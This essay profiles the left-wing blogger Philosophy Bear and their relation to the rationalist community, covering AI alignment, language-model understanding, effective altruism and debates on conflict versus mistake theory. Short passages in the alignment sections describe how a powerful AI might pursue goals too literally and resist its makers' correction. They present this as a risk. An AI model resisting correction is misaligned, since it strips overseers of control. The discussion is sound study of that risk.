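# Philosophy Bear's left-wing critique of the rationalist community

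## Who Philosophy Bear is and how they stand to the rationalists

Philosophy Bear is the pseudonym of a left-wing blogger in Australia who writes about philosophy, politics and economics. They also post on LessWrong, the central forum of the rationalist community, a network of writers and readers who try to reason better. Members of this community worried about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) long before most politicians or academics did. Philosophy Bear shares that worry and some of the community's habits of argument, but approaches both from a left-wing perspective.

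### The blog and its author's convictions

The blog used to be called de Pony Sum. According to *Philosophy bear*, its entry in Reletter's newsletter directory, the author has published 392 issues, all free, and describes themselves as a "philosopher & political economist". Philosophy Bear writes about a wide range of subjects, and only occasionally about the rationalists. Between September and November 2025, they defended fare-dodging by poor passengers, disagreed at length with a Reddit forum that judges people's behaviour, suggested that creatine might be worth a try, and asked what capitalists will do once capital no longer needs them.

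Philosophy Bear states their ethics most plainly in an undated thread answering readers' questions. They call themselves a consequentialist, meaning someone who judges acts by their results. They think the results that matter are mostly the welfare of sentient beings, but allow that other things may matter in some circumstances. They hold an "objective list" view of welfare, on which several goods (friendship and knowledge are the usual examples) make a person's life go better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. They contrast this with simpler theories that reduce welfare to pleasure or to getting what one wants.

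In the thread, Philosophy Bear presents their politics more as a temperament than a programme. When a reader asked what had formed their outlook, they listed "instinctively leftwing sympathies", an interest in the humanities and "high decoupling", a common rationalist term for the habit of judging a claim apart from its associations and the person who makes it. Another reader wondered whether speeding up capitalism might be a way to get beyond it. Philosophy Bear answered that faster technological growth is wise, except for some biotechnology and artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work), but they thought people often wrongly equate it with faster capitalism. This distinction lets them share the rationalists' hopes for technology without the libertarian politics (a preference for free markets and a small state) that many outsiders associate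 with the community.

### The rationalist community and why it turned to AI

The rationalists are an online community unconnected to the rationalism of Descartes. Sheon Han, in *Rat Traps*, traces their style of writing to the comments section of Overcoming Bias, then a group blog about errors of judgement and now the personal blog of the economist Robin Hanson. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent contributor, founded LessWrong in 2009 as a forum for "applied rationality". His long series of posts on the theory of knowledge, ethics, quantum physics and how to change one's mind, known as the Sequences, became the community's founding texts. Within a few years, the forum's leading writers had started their own blogs.

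The most widely read of these was Slate Star Codex, by a psychiatrist who writes as Scott Alexander and later continued the blog as Astral Codex Ten. Slow Boring, the journalist Matthew Yglesias's newsletter, pointed out that its readership extended well beyond the community, to high-ranking Silicon Valley executives and to Ross Douthat and Ezra Klein, two of the best-known political columnists in the United States.

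Many of LessWrong's first readers were already thinking about the future of AI when they came to it as a forum about clear thinking. Reason (2021) notes in *Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language* that Yudkowsky brought LessWrong an audience from Overcoming Bias, various futurist mailing lists and the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of superhuman AI.

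They worried about AI risk, the danger that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. Much of the technical work on this danger concerns alignment, also called the control problem, the problem of building AI systems that do what people want and do not turn against them. Philosophy Bear explains the difficulty with a genie in *The AI Control Problem in a wider intellectual context*, one of the essays they posted to LessWrong. The genie bears no malice but carries out every wish in the most direct way, so a person who wishes for a tonne of gold gets it on top of them. A powerful machine that pursued its stated goal just as literally could do great harm. A badly designed superintelligence might also refuse to let its makers correct it after launch, so they would need a solution before they built it.

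Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, overlaps with the rationalists in people and ideas. In the question thread a reader divided it into six strands:

- a philosophical argument that the well-off ought to give away more of their money
- charities that bring money and medical help to poor countries
- animal welfare organisations, particularly ones with a scientific bent
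- research groups outside the universities that look for the most important causes
- a very large subset of those groups that works only on AI
- a general culture of utilitarian futurism on the edges of the technology industry

Philosophy Bear called this a fair summary. The fifth strand grew fast once large donors took an interest. Open Philanthropy is an EA funder that spends the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its grants for "longtermist" causes, which aim to protect the distant future, rose from $2 million in 2015 to more than $100 million in 2021, according to a comment on Astral Codex Ten that appears to repeat press figures. Some people in this world went on to build AI themselves. Han recalls that an attentive reader of the rationalist blogs could watch the formation of the group that became Anthropic, now one of the leading AI companies.

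The best available figures don't support the rationalist community's reputation for libertarian politics, though Han writes that admitting to reading rationalist blogs can feel like a social misstep in liberal or progressive circles. In the 2024 survey of Astral Codex Ten readers, which Han describes as the nearest thing to a census of the community, about 20% identified as libertarian, 35% as liberal and 30% as social democratic. People who answer a blog's survey are not the whole community, and "liberal" can describe a wide range of views, but left-leaning rationalists are evidently not rare.

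In *Conflict Vs. Mistake*, a January 2018 Slate Star Codex essay on two ways of understanding politics, Alexander repeated an observation that the blog drew people from across the political spectrum "except Marxists". He wondered whether this was because he had treated every position except theirs with respect.

### A participant on LessWrong

Philosophy Bear's first involvement with LessWrong, judging by their posts there, concerned AI. Around the turn of 2023, they were reposting their existing AI essays on the forum and editing them for a free online book. In *Regarding Blake Lemoine's claim that LaMDA is 'sentient', he might be right*, an essay about a Google chatbot, they said they wanted comments because they planned to rewrite parts before publication.

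When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began to behave erratically in February 2023, Philosophy Bear reposted the essay as *Republishing an old essay in light of current news on Bing's AI*. Both versions include another commenter's objection that a player who impersonates Napoleon in a guessing game does not briefly become Napoleon. Philosophy Bear printed it with a reply because they thought it was probably the most important objection to their argument.

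Elsewhere on the forum, Philosophy Bear said they would also cross-post other pieces from the blog, "particularly those with special relevance to this community". They read that relevance broadly. One post with this announcement starts from the double meaning of the word "cynical", and another from the narcissism of people's inner voices. Both subjects would appeal to people who like to examine their own thinking, but neither is about the rationalists as a group.

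The control problem essay led to a friendly exchange with a LessWrong reader. Philosophy Bear had admitted in the essay to not knowing much about computer science, and the reader shared a list of the forum's posts on "natural abstractions", the idea that the world favours certain concepts, so that very different minds might arrive at the same ones. Philosophy Bear thanked the reader and saw a likeness to a theory in the philosophy of language. The reader recommended the essay to others, saying that its author seemed a fairly well trained philosopher and that its central term, "thick concepts", already had a history in philosophy. According to Reason, critics have accused LessWrong of having "badly reinvented" much of analytic philosophy, so it is somewhat ironic that a LessWrong reader was pointing a philosopher to the philosophical literature.

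Philosophy Bear was open about their politics when they posted there. The control problem essay discusses a famous imaginary case by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, in which trapped explorers kill and eat one of their group to survive, under a statute that punishes every wilful killing with death. Conservative jurists tend to say that the law is plain, however tragic the result. Left-wing jurists answer that nobody applies the statute as written, since it would then require the state to execute the executioner. Philosophy Bear wrote, "My sympathies obviously lie with the leftists here, but it's possible I'm wrong."

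A second example in the essay concerns wages. Philosophy Bear had earlier presented figures showing that the average inflation-adjusted pay of American production and non-supervisory workers had not risen since 1964. Critics objected that the figures left out benefits such as health insurance. Philosophy Bear answered them, then raised two objections they had missed. The first was that the racial make-up of the workforce had changed, so the average could stay flat even if every group's pay rose. The second was that more people had become supervisors, so the remaining workers might be less skilled on average. Philosophy Bear replied to both that the question was how the working class had fared as a class.

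Rationalists expect a good arguer to look for the best case against their own claim and to state it for opponents who have not thought of it. Philosophy Bear's emphasis on class is not typical of rationalists. It puts Philosophy Bear closer to the readers Alexander found missing than to the liberals in the survey, although it does not make Philosophy Bear a Marxist.

They also direct people to the community for help. A physics student wrote in the question thread that they wanted to go into AI safety research, partly because of Philosophy Bear and the rationalist blogs. Philosophy Bear advised the student to contact possible supervisors "like crazy" and look for one who would commit in advance to work on alignment. They also suggested advertising on rationalist and EA sites, posting to the Slate Star Codex forum on Reddit, and asking Scott Alexander personally to spread the word. Philosophy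 Bear would be unlikely to give this advice if they regarded these circles as useless or sinister.

Philosophy Bear also shares some of the rationalists' smaller habits. The menu of Philosophy Bear's blog has a heading for "Errors and mistakes", and rationalists prize public correction. Han describes another rationalist custom, opening a post with a note on how confident the author is. Philosophy Bear does much the same in a LessWrong post that starts from a tweet by the writer Cate Hall, warning that the thoughts are "very preliminary" and meant to offer ideas for discussion.

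### An outsider by temperament, place and politics

In the reply about the six strands of EA, Philosophy Bear said they were by nature "not a joiner" and had therefore learned less about the movement than they might have. They added that they live in Australia, far from the San Francisco Bay Area and Oxford, where much of EA has its offices and social life. Because they watch EA mostly from a distance, their considerable approval of its work is better evidence about the movement's ideas and published results than about how its organisations treat people or make decisions.

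The political distance is harder to measure, since so many rationalists place themselves left of centre. It shows most clearly in Philosophy Bear's view of what they call the "tech nerd sphere", a much larger group that includes EA and figures such as the investor Peter Thiel. Philosophy Bear finds this sphere as a whole "quite scary".

Their interest in AI risk also sets them somewhat apart on the left. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes a left that has largely refused to engage seriously with AI, and quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who thinks this will come to be seen as a generational mistake. Philosophy Bear has been writing about AI since at least 2022. In 2026 they published "The Agenda", a post about why ordinary people worry about large AI risks while elites mostly do not.

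Readers have to piece together Philosophy Bear's opinion of the rationalists from texts on different subjects. The LaMDA essay of 2022 and the control problem essay, which reached LessWrong around the start of 2023, address rationalist readers but are about AI. "The Agenda" is about public and elite opinion. The undated question thread contains the most direct judgements of any group, but they concern EA and the tech nerd sphere, and it mentions rationalist sites only as places to ask for help. Its praise of EA and criticism of the wider technology world therefore apply to the rationalists only as far as they share those groups' members and ideas.

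## What Philosophy Bear thinks the rationalists got right

Philosophy Bear shares the rationalists' worry about advanced AI, but says little about who raised it first. Philosophy Bear expresses approval most directly in the question thread, writing that they "broadly support" effective altruism's work on AI. In another comment there, which sounds sympathetic but may be a reader's, the commenter asks how people will come to see "those who tried to prepare in advance" as more of them realise that artificial general intelligence is near.

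Philosophy Bear agrees with the rationalists that advanced AI is dangerous. They also accept a central piece of the rationalists' reasoning, that a powerful machine could do great harm by pursuing a badly described goal, but Philosophy Bear defends it with examples from philosophy and law instead of rationalist texts. Philosophy Bear's AI essays on LessWrong do not discuss whether the rationalists were brave to give such an odd warning early and in public.

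### Why it is hard to tell a machine what we want

In *The AI Control Problem in a wider intellectual context*, Philosophy Bear first considers the obvious solution of programming the machine to help us, and illustrates why this might fail with a genie that drops a tonne of gold on the person who wished for it. The person can see at once that the wish has gone wrong, but could not have written instructions that ruled out every such accident.

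Philosophy Bear uses the idea of a "thick concept" to explain why AI alignment is difficult. People can tell fairly easily whether a case falls under a thick concept, but they find it almost impossible to write rules that a machine could use to sort cases correctly. Human ideas of the good are full of thick concepts, such as flourishing, autonomy and rights, so we can often tell whether a computer has respected the good, but we can't give it step-by-step instructions for doing so. Philosophy Bear calls the general difficulty "the problem of conceptual richness" and treats alignment as one case of it.

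Philosophers usually use "thick concept" more narrowly, for concepts such as cruelty that both describe and judge. Philosophy Bear was not sure of their own definition, because people sometimes disagree about the cases as well as the rules.

Most of the essay is about fields that met this difficulty earlier. Philosophy Bear estimates that analytic philosophers have spent hundreds of thousands of person-years looking for exact definitions, without success. Even "bachelor" is hard to define. If it means an unmarried adult man, then the pope is a bachelor, and so is an unmarried man with twelve children and a loving partner of thirty years.

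Early AI researchers had similar trouble trying to write intelligence down as rules. Their approach worked for some important tasks, including diagnosing disease, but failed at most everyday ones. Philosophy Bear repeats a joke about a programmer who can't understand why self-driving cars keep hitting things, when the code only needs a rule that if the car is going to hit something, it shouldn't. But a camera supplies only a grid of colour values, and a programmer would hardly know where to begin writing rules that use the grid to identify the objects around the car.

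Lawyers and statisticians have found ways to cope. Lawmakers put words like "reasonable" into statutes and leave the hard cases to a judge's discretion. The drawbacks are that people can't always know in advance what the law requires, and unelected judges end up making some of it. Social scientists analyze their data in many slightly different ways to answer the same question, then check whether the results agree. Teachers do something similar when they give students a rough rule, warn them about exceptions and let them learn the rest from experience.

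Philosophy Bear concludes that people will probably never solve the alignment problem by writing out a procedure that a machine can follow mindlessly, though that is the solution they would most like. Philosophy Bear hopes that alignment researchers can learn from how other fields, such as law and statistics, manage without such a procedure. The comparison explains well why careful programming is not enough, but it helps less with finding a solution. Lawyers and statisticians fall back on human judgement when their rules run out, and human judgement is a weak safeguard against a machine that is cleverer than its supervisors and may resist correction.

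Machine learning has also changed the problem, because developers now train AI systems on examples instead of writing out definitions. A modern chatbot can tell that a person who wishes for gold doesn't want to be crushed by it. The harder question now is whether a system that understands what people want will reliably act on it.

### Whether language models understand the world

Philosophy Bear has also long argued that language models, the programs behind chatbots, can learn about the world from text alone. In *Recent advances in Natural Language Processing* (2019), they admitted that they had once assumed a computer would need something like sight and hearing before it could show common sense.

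Then programs came close to human scores on the Winograd schema, which tests whether they can work out what a pronoun refers to. One example is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. A reader needs to know something about councils and protests to tell which group is meant.

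The best example in the 2019 essay came from a rationalist, Scott Alexander. Philosophy Bear had finished a draft but decided it was not good enough to publish, partly because its main point was so abstract. They then read that Alexander had trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to play chess using only written records of moves. Philosophy Bear called this "the perfect example", because the rules of chess had become a kind of grammar that the model could pick up from the notation. They left open whether the model could analyse a position or had only memorised openings.

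They gave a fuller version of the argument in *ChatGPT understands language*, a reply to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the writer Freddie deBoer, who both thought that such models only track which words go together. The core of it runs as follows:

- If X models Y and Y models Z, and each model is faithful enough, then X models Z.
- GPT is a very good model of language.
- A very large body of text is a very good model of the world, because its authors relied on their own understanding of the world when they wrote it.
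- GPT is therefore probably a model of the world.

Philosophy Bear adds that anything that contains a detailed model of a subject and can use it to solve difficult problems about the subject usually understands that subject to some degree.

Philosophy Bear compares GPT with an imaginary program called VisionPredictor, which starts from patches of colour that mean nothing in themselves and learns to predict what a camera will see next. If it became very good at this, most people would accept that it had formed some idea of chairs and trees, since there is no other efficient way to predict how the patches will change. Philosophy Bear sees no reason to hold a program that starts from words to a stricter standard.

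Philosophy Bear suspects that people's intuitions about text come from very small samples. Someone who hears only that all qubos are shrimbos and all shrimbos are tubis learns nothing useful about any of them, but a language model learns from billions of words.

LessWrong readers raised some good objections. One pointed out that people often need a diagram to assemble even a simple object, which suggests that language is a rather poor model of the world. Another asked ChatGPT about a one-kilogram cube that hits a stationary ten-kilogram table at four metres per second. ChatGPT chose the right formula for their shared speed after the collision, but answered four metres per second instead of about 0.36.

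A third reader distinguished having an inaccurate model of the world from having none, and ChatGPT's mistake fits the first description better. The reader also cited a study in which a language model learned the board game Othello from lists of valid moves and, according to the researchers, developed a model of the board. This is more direct evidence for Philosophy Bear's view than fluent conversation is, although a board game is far simpler than the world.

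Philosophy Bear took the argument further in *Republishing an old essay in light of current news on Bing's AI*, suggesting that the best way to predict what someone will write may be to simulate that person's beliefs and desires. If so, a language model might create something that differs from a person only in degree. Rationalists are often willing to explore ideas that most people consider absurd, and Philosophy Bear was willing to explore this one, though they thought Google's LaMDA very probably fell short of personhood.

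AI systems are now far more capable than those discussed in these essays. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, by the evaluation group METR (2026), reported that the best public models complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, most of them in software. AI systems have also proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. Predictions that language models would soon reach a low limit on their abilities now look wrong. Philosophy Bear's narrower claim about learning from text alone is harder to judge from these successes, because developers now also train models on images and through practice at tasks.

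Philosophy Bear's argument about understanding affects how seriously a person takes AI risk, because it removes a reason to dismiss that risk. The writer Cory Doctorow, whom Transformer quotes, calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine", and anyone who agrees has little reason to fear that it will take control.

### Effective altruism and the tech nerd sphere

Philosophy Bear's warmest praise goes to effective altruism (EA). The reader who divided the movement into six strands liked its medical charities and animal welfare organisations, but was slightly wary of its AI groups and very wary of its futurist culture. Philosophy Bear replied that they broadly supported EA's work on AI, animal welfare and eliminating disease, and that its "first-order effects have been remarkably good", meaning its direct results, such as the illnesses a charity prevents. Philosophy Bear gave no figures or examples,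 so the reply gives a sceptic little reason to agree.

Philosophy Bear also values EA for its influence on people in the tech nerd sphere. Some of these people do not fit into "existing left frameworks", and EA gives them "a way of relating to a broad humanitarianism". Philosophy Bear doubts that they would get any better without it.

Another exchange in the thread makes this more plausible. A reader observed that many people in or near EA and rationalism had felt like outsiders. Some of them came to believe in solidarity and liberal pluralism, while others turned to Ayn Rand or to neo-reaction, a movement that wants a ruling elite. Philosophy Bear answered that their own views came from a large mix of traits and experiences, and that a different mix could have reversed some of them. If people's politics depend so much on circumstance, a movement that directs clever outsiders towards helping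 strangers could do a lot of good. But EA may mostly attract people who already wanted to help, and Philosophy Bear offers no evidence either way.

This verdict applies to EA, not to the rationalists as such. A person can spend years on LessWrong learning to reason about probability without giving anything to charity. Praise for EA's humanitarianism also leaves open whether rationalist politics lean libertarian.

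### Testing the credit for foresight

Some people in and around the rationalist community were early to worry about the risks of AI. In 2007 Carl Shulman, who had spent years studying threats to humanity's survival, concluded that "the risk of an artificial intelligence with inadequately specified goals dominates". Shulman expected attempts to build AI to continue and to become more likely to succeed as computers improved, and thought that making it safe would require solving extremely difficult problems in philosophy and computer science. Philosophy Bear made a similar argument about fifteen years later in the control problem essay. blakestacey, a commenter on a forum hostile to the rationalists, quoted Shulman's post and called it "hilarious".

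Far fewer people find the subject funny now. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* reports a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In November, according to Al Jazeera, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. Those risks include much besides extinction, but governments are taking the subject seriously.

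Public attention to AI risk has risen and fallen. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) recalls that more than 30,000 people signed an open letter demanding a pause in AI development, and that people then moved on to using AI for work and for planning their children's birthday parties. Nate Soares, a close colleague of Yudkowsky, kept warning about extinction.

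In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a long-time LessWrong reader recalls finding Yudkowsky's case intellectually convincing in 2022 but doing little about it. The danger felt real to them only after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

Widespread concern about AI does not prove that the rationalists caused it, or that they were right. Cinema audiences saw a murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* in 1968, and many people may have become worried by watching AI improve. The rationalists' more distinctive contribution was to explain how a machine could be dangerous without malice, and to treat this as a research problem decades before most people saw a need.

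Some critics reject that explanation. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for critics to answer, and their title also implies that no evidence could count against its predictions. They run an AI company, Mechanize, so they have an interest in the outcome, but the complaint deserves an answer. Later events can't confirm a theory that fits whatever happens. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* describes how someone who believed for about a decade that AI was humanity's greatest threat lost that belief after reading the physicist David Deutsch. This writer now thinks the rationalists misunderstand knowledge, prediction and what it is to be a person.

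The rationalists deserve more credit for noticing the problem than for their most confident forecasts, because nobody can yet check a prediction of extinction.

A more awkward objection is that the early warnings may have increased the danger. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly credited Yudkowsky with a critical role in the decision to start the company. Anthropic's founders also came from circles that overlapped with the rationalists. A reader in Philosophy Bear's question thread made the related complaint that longtermism had encouraged people to build superintelligence quickly, to avoid wasting the enormous future it might make possible.

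Defenders can reply that a warning may be correct even if some people respond to it badly. They can also argue, as Shulman expected in 2007, that better computers would have led someone to build powerful AI anyway, perhaps someone who cared less about safety. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the rationalists are to blame for the technology's existence. It is a weaker answer to the charge that they made it arrive sooner, since a delay of even a few years would have given researchers more time to work on alignment. Philosophy Bear's praise for EA's "first-order effects" does not settle the matter, because inspiring someone else to start an AI company is an indirect effect.

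## What Philosophy Bear faults in rationalist politics and argument

Philosophy Bear criticises the culture around the rationalists more directly than the rationalists themselves, finding the tech nerd sphere scary and objecting to people treating faster technology and faster capitalism as the same thing. Other people on the left, several of them devoted readers of Scott Alexander, have made a fuller case against rationalist politics. Much of their argument is about whether rationalists take power and class seriously.

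### Power and class

In *Conflict Vs. Mistake*, Alexander developed a Reddit user's distinction between mistake theorists and conflict theorists. Mistake theorists treat politics like medicine, with the state as the patient and people who disagree about policy as doctors who disagree about the cure. Conflict theorists treat politics as a war between groups with different interests.

A dispute over the minimum wage shows the difference. Suppose farm workers earn $9 an hour for a 40-hour week, and a new law would raise their pay to $12. A mistake theorist wants to know how employers would respond. If they cut the working week to 36 hours, each worker's weekly pay rises from $360 to $432. If they cut it to 28 hours, it falls to $336. The workers earn more as long as they lose less than a quarter of their hours, so economists should try to measure the likely cut. Alexander considered this a hard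 question, because studies of the minimum wage have produced conflicting results.

A conflict theorist thinks first about the farm's owner, who would oppose the law even if it made the workers better off. The owner can pay for lobbyists and for studies that predict disaster. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander illustrated this view with an employee who asks for a raise. The employee and the boss can debate it, but the outcome depends largely on how much power each has.

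In the control problem essay, Philosophy Bear discusses American wages with a mistake theorist's care over statistics and a conflict theorist's attention to class. They do not use either label in the question thread.

Omniorthogonal (2018) made the bluntest accusation of blindness to conflict. Alexander had complained that Silicon Valley had become a "giant hatefest" even though "Nobody has any real policy disagreements". The post read this as "a dread of conflict so complete" that Alexander could no longer imagine real disagreement. But Alexander was writing about quarrels in Silicon Valley, so the remark is weak evidence of how he sees politics in general.

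Alexander's left-wing readers were gentler and more persuasive. In a comment he reprinted in Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Conflict Vs. Mistake* (2018), a reader who was more or less a Marxist wrote that leftists all understand the liberal idea that we are all in this together, while even very clever liberals can go a long time without considering that politics might be a clash of interests.

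To explain why mistake theorists value free speech, Alexander imagined a hospital owned by the drug company Pfizer that fires doctors who prescribe other companies' drugs and suppresses studies of side effects. He argued that any sensible patient would leave for a hospital that allowed all viewpoints. A Tumblr user called unknought replied that the patient's trouble comes from a powerful company pursuing its own interests, as a conflict theorist would expect. Alexander accepted this and two related objections.

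He still thought the distinction was useful. He wrote that everyone sensible knows selfish interest groups exist, but that people disagree about how much of politics these groups explain. Some see a government that mostly feeds the hungry and cares for the old, with some corruption, while others see one that exists to reward its supporters and feeds some hungry people incidentally.

Another reader, John Schilling, gave the best defence of mistake theory. Schilling granted that the rich may try to enrich themselves at the expense of the poor, but argued that in almost all real conflicts everyone does best with a negotiated settlement, and that the facts, including the balance of power, allow only a fairly narrow range of deals. If a union and an employer fight for months and then sign a deal they could have foreseen at the start, both have made a mistake, even though their interests differ.

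This defence concedes a lot to the left, because if the possible deals depend on the balance of power, workers can get a better deal by joining a union before they negotiate. Ben Wave, a Marxist who mostly thinks like a mistake theorist, gave much the same advice in the same set of comments. He recommended finding people who share your values, uniting with them to gain power, and using that power to negotiate.

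In a comment on a later Astral Codex Ten essay, someone who appears to be Alexander himself questions whether self-interest explains much political activity. The commenter argues that one person's efforts almost never change a policy, so someone who cared only about their own material interests would ignore politics, or just vote every few years for lower taxes on themselves. People who spend their evenings arguing about immigration online must have some other motive. This is a good argument against the idea that voters are selfish, but a weaker one against the idea that businesses are, because a company that stands to lose millions from one regulation has a strong reason to hire a lobbyist.

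Conflict theorists can also appeal to history. EA Forum's *Conflict theory vs. mistake theory* summarises an argument by Richard Ngo, a prominent LessWrong user, that conflict theory did more for political progress through most of human history, even if mistake theory is more useful now. Designing a more rational tax code may now be a better idea than demanding higher taxes on the rich, but progressive taxation arguably exists because of such demands. Mistake theorists can answer that someone still has to work out when fighting is worthwhile, and conflict theory offers little help with that.

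In Slate Star Codex's *SSC Survey Data On Models Of Political Conflict* (2018), Alexander reported that about 80% of his readers thought intellectual failure did more than moral failure to explain why people are wrong about politics, compared with about 60% of workers on Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. He also combined the answers to several questions into a rough score, from 0 for the most mistake-theorist answers to 1 for the most conflict-theorist ones.

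| Readers' politics | Blame intellectual failure | Conflict theory score |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian | 87% | 0.27 |
| Liberal | 81% | 0.26 |
| Neo-reactionary | 77% | 0.34 |
| Social democratic | 74% | 0.35 |
| Conservative | 72% | 0.30 |
| Alt-right | 65% | 0.43 |
| Marxist | 62% | 0.54 |

Marxists had the highest conflict theory score, yet most of them blamed intellectual failure. The question about failure was a poor test of the distinction because, as one commenter pointed out, a person can see politics as a struggle between interests without thinking that either side is evil. A tenant may understand why a landlord wants a higher rent and still vote against the landlord's candidate.

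### Faster technology and faster capitalism

Philosophy Bear's most useful remark about free-market politics is that faster technological growth and faster capitalism are "often (wrongly) equated". They did not say who equates them or accuse the rationalists of doing so. But the distinction matters for a community that is enthusiastic about technology and has a reputation for libertarianism.

Technology can advance without capitalism. A commenter on an Astral Codex Ten essay answered a vaccine sceptic by asking how "Big Pharma" could have persuaded Soviet rulers to make childhood vaccination compulsory. Soviet scientists and officials had their own reasons to want vaccines. Capitalism can also expand without new technology, as when a private company buys a town's water supply and raises the price.

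People who separate their views on technology from their views on economics can't simply infer one from the other. A libertarian who praises vaccines and cheap computers still has to show that lower taxes or weaker unions would produce more of them. Disliking drug companies doesn't give a socialist a reason to dislike their drugs. People can also judge each technology separately, as Philosophy Bear does with artificial general intelligence.

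The distinction matters most for AI. Companies that compete for customers and investors have a strong incentive to build more powerful systems quickly. Someone who wants to slow AI down will probably have to restrain a market, even if they would leave most others alone.

A rationalist who favours free markets can accept all this and still reasonably reply that capitalism drives technological progress, even if the two are different things. Inventors and investors take risks partly because a successful product can make them rich, and competition punishes firms that stop improving. The Soviet Union vaccinated its children, but it fell far behind the West in computing. In their brief answer, Philosophy Bear does not say what would replace the profit motive. The reader who had asked them about speeding up capitalism recalled Philosophy Bear supporting "post capitalist" economic structures, but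 Philosophy Bear does not describe any in the answer.

### How libertarian the rationalists are

Only about a fifth of readers in the 2024 Astral Codex Ten survey identified as libertarian. One LessWrong commenter, quoting from memory, said American rationalists are about 60% Democrats, 30% libertarians and less than 10% Republicans. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the commenter's are about party support rather than political philosophy, but both suggest that libertarians are a large minority.

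The comment comes from a discussion in *jenn s shortform*. The LessWrong user jenn started it with a theory about why the community had moved somewhat to the right. jenn said, with low confidence, that the typical rationalist now seemed to have libertarian sympathies. Someone replied that this had already been true ten years earlier. Another participant found from several years of LessWrong's own surveys that the proportion of liberals had stayed about the same. jenn agreed that rationalists were still very progressive and corrected the original post, but maintained that there had been a small shift.

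The writing that readers see can change while their opinions stay the same. jenn's evidence was mostly about the writing, including more links to right-wing authors such as Richard Hanania and more praise for free markets. A participant in the same discussion remembered several posts making "the EA case for Trump", the most popular by Ngo, but none in favour of Kamala Harris. The commenter who recalled the party figures thought this was easy to explain, because most of the community reliably votes Democratic and hardly needs a special argument to do so. If so, counting posts makes the community look more right-wing than it is, because people are more likely to write about their unusual opinions.

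In a separate exchange on LessWrong, one user called the site very pro-capitalist and thought this had probably contributed to its lack of economically left-wing thinkers on AI. The user was surprised by this lack, because Marx also believed that societies rise and fall according to whether they help or hinder the growth of productive power. They left open whether LessWrong was wrong about capitalism. They wondered whether to blame AI capitalists for the danger instead of AI researchers and companies, but doubted that the Soviet or Chinese systems would handle it any better.

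A second user answered that the left itself had caused the problem. In their experience, right-wing people mix description and judgement when they discuss economics, but left-wing people only talk about what ought to happen. The user concluded that anyone who explains how scarcity raises prices therefore sounds as if they approve of the increase. Nothing identifies either user as Philosophy Bear.

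The second user has a point. In a January 2026 LessWrong post, "Rents Are High, But Not Skyrocketing", the writer describes hearing that rents are rising very fast but not finding this in the data. An angry tenant might take the post as a defence of landlords, although its title says that rents are high. But writers also express political views through what they choose to describe. Someone who often explains how rent control discourages building, but never mentions how landlords lobby against new housing, can mislead people without writing a false sentence.

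The second user's explanation also leaves out a lot of left-wing thought. Marx wrote at length about how economies work, and Philosophy Bear was willing to discuss objections to their wage figures that their critics had missed. Other causes may matter more. Transformer quotes several left-leaning magazines that dismiss language models, including N+1, which wrote that the models do not offer "judgment, let alone intelligence". A reader who believes this has little reason to visit a forum about the dangers of superhuman AI, regardless of how the forum treats capitalism.

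### Habits of argument

Philosophy Bear shares one of the rationalists' most controversial habits, high decoupling. Critics on the left often dislike it because it involves assessing a claim without considering who benefits from it.

Alexander's mistake theorists decouple in this way, and think it silly to complain that a billionaire paid for an argument. Jack Lecter, a commenter on Alexander's original essay, gave a good reason to agree with them, which is that bad people with selfish motives are sometimes right. In his example, rich people fund scientists who warn that a higher minimum wage will make a volcano erupt. The public ignores the warning because of who paid for it, and then the volcano erupts.

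Even so, it can make sense to ask who paid for an argument. Most people can't check technical claims themselves, and money affects which studies exist. One left-wing Tumblr user pointed out that Peter Thiel had given $1,627,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that works on AI risk, and described Alexander as affiliated with it. Alexander replied that he had only done a few weeks of writing for the institute years earlier, and had donated to it. But the Tumblr user had mentioned the money to argue that calling someone a paid shill is useless without also showing that the person is wrong, and most rationalists would agree.

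Some of Alexander's readers complained about his love of classification, and one compared him to a carpenter who thinks people must build everything with nails or everything with screws. A Marxist reader made a more serious objection, that the label "conflict theorist" gives people an excuse to stop listening. Alexander came close to giving that excuse in his essay. He predicted that conflict theorists would not respond to criticism by "politely explaining why you're incorrect", but within five days he was publishing polite explanations from Marxists.

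Alexander has also defended the community against critics who don't know it well. His Slate Star Codex post *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls* compares them to someone who has never read any economics but is sure that economists think greed is the only human motive. This is a fair response to people who assume that rationalists have never heard of emotions, but it doesn't answer the Marxists who had been reading his blog for years.

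Rationalists criticise their own habits too. A commenter in the discussion that jenn started wrote that many rationalists enjoy defying common sense because it makes them feel clever, and that they remember the occasional prediction that came true and forget the ones that failed. jenn suggested, more kindly, that the community attracts people who get unusually irritated when respectable opinion endorses something obviously false. Around 2010 they were annoyed by Christians who rejected evolution, and more recently by bad arguments for social justice. Such people may notice errors that others politely ignore, but they will also pay most attention to whoever annoys them most. In a post that another participant quoted, the LessWrong writer Wei Dai worried about the left's intolerance of open discussion, but admitted that the right might be just as intolerant in ways Dai was less able to see.

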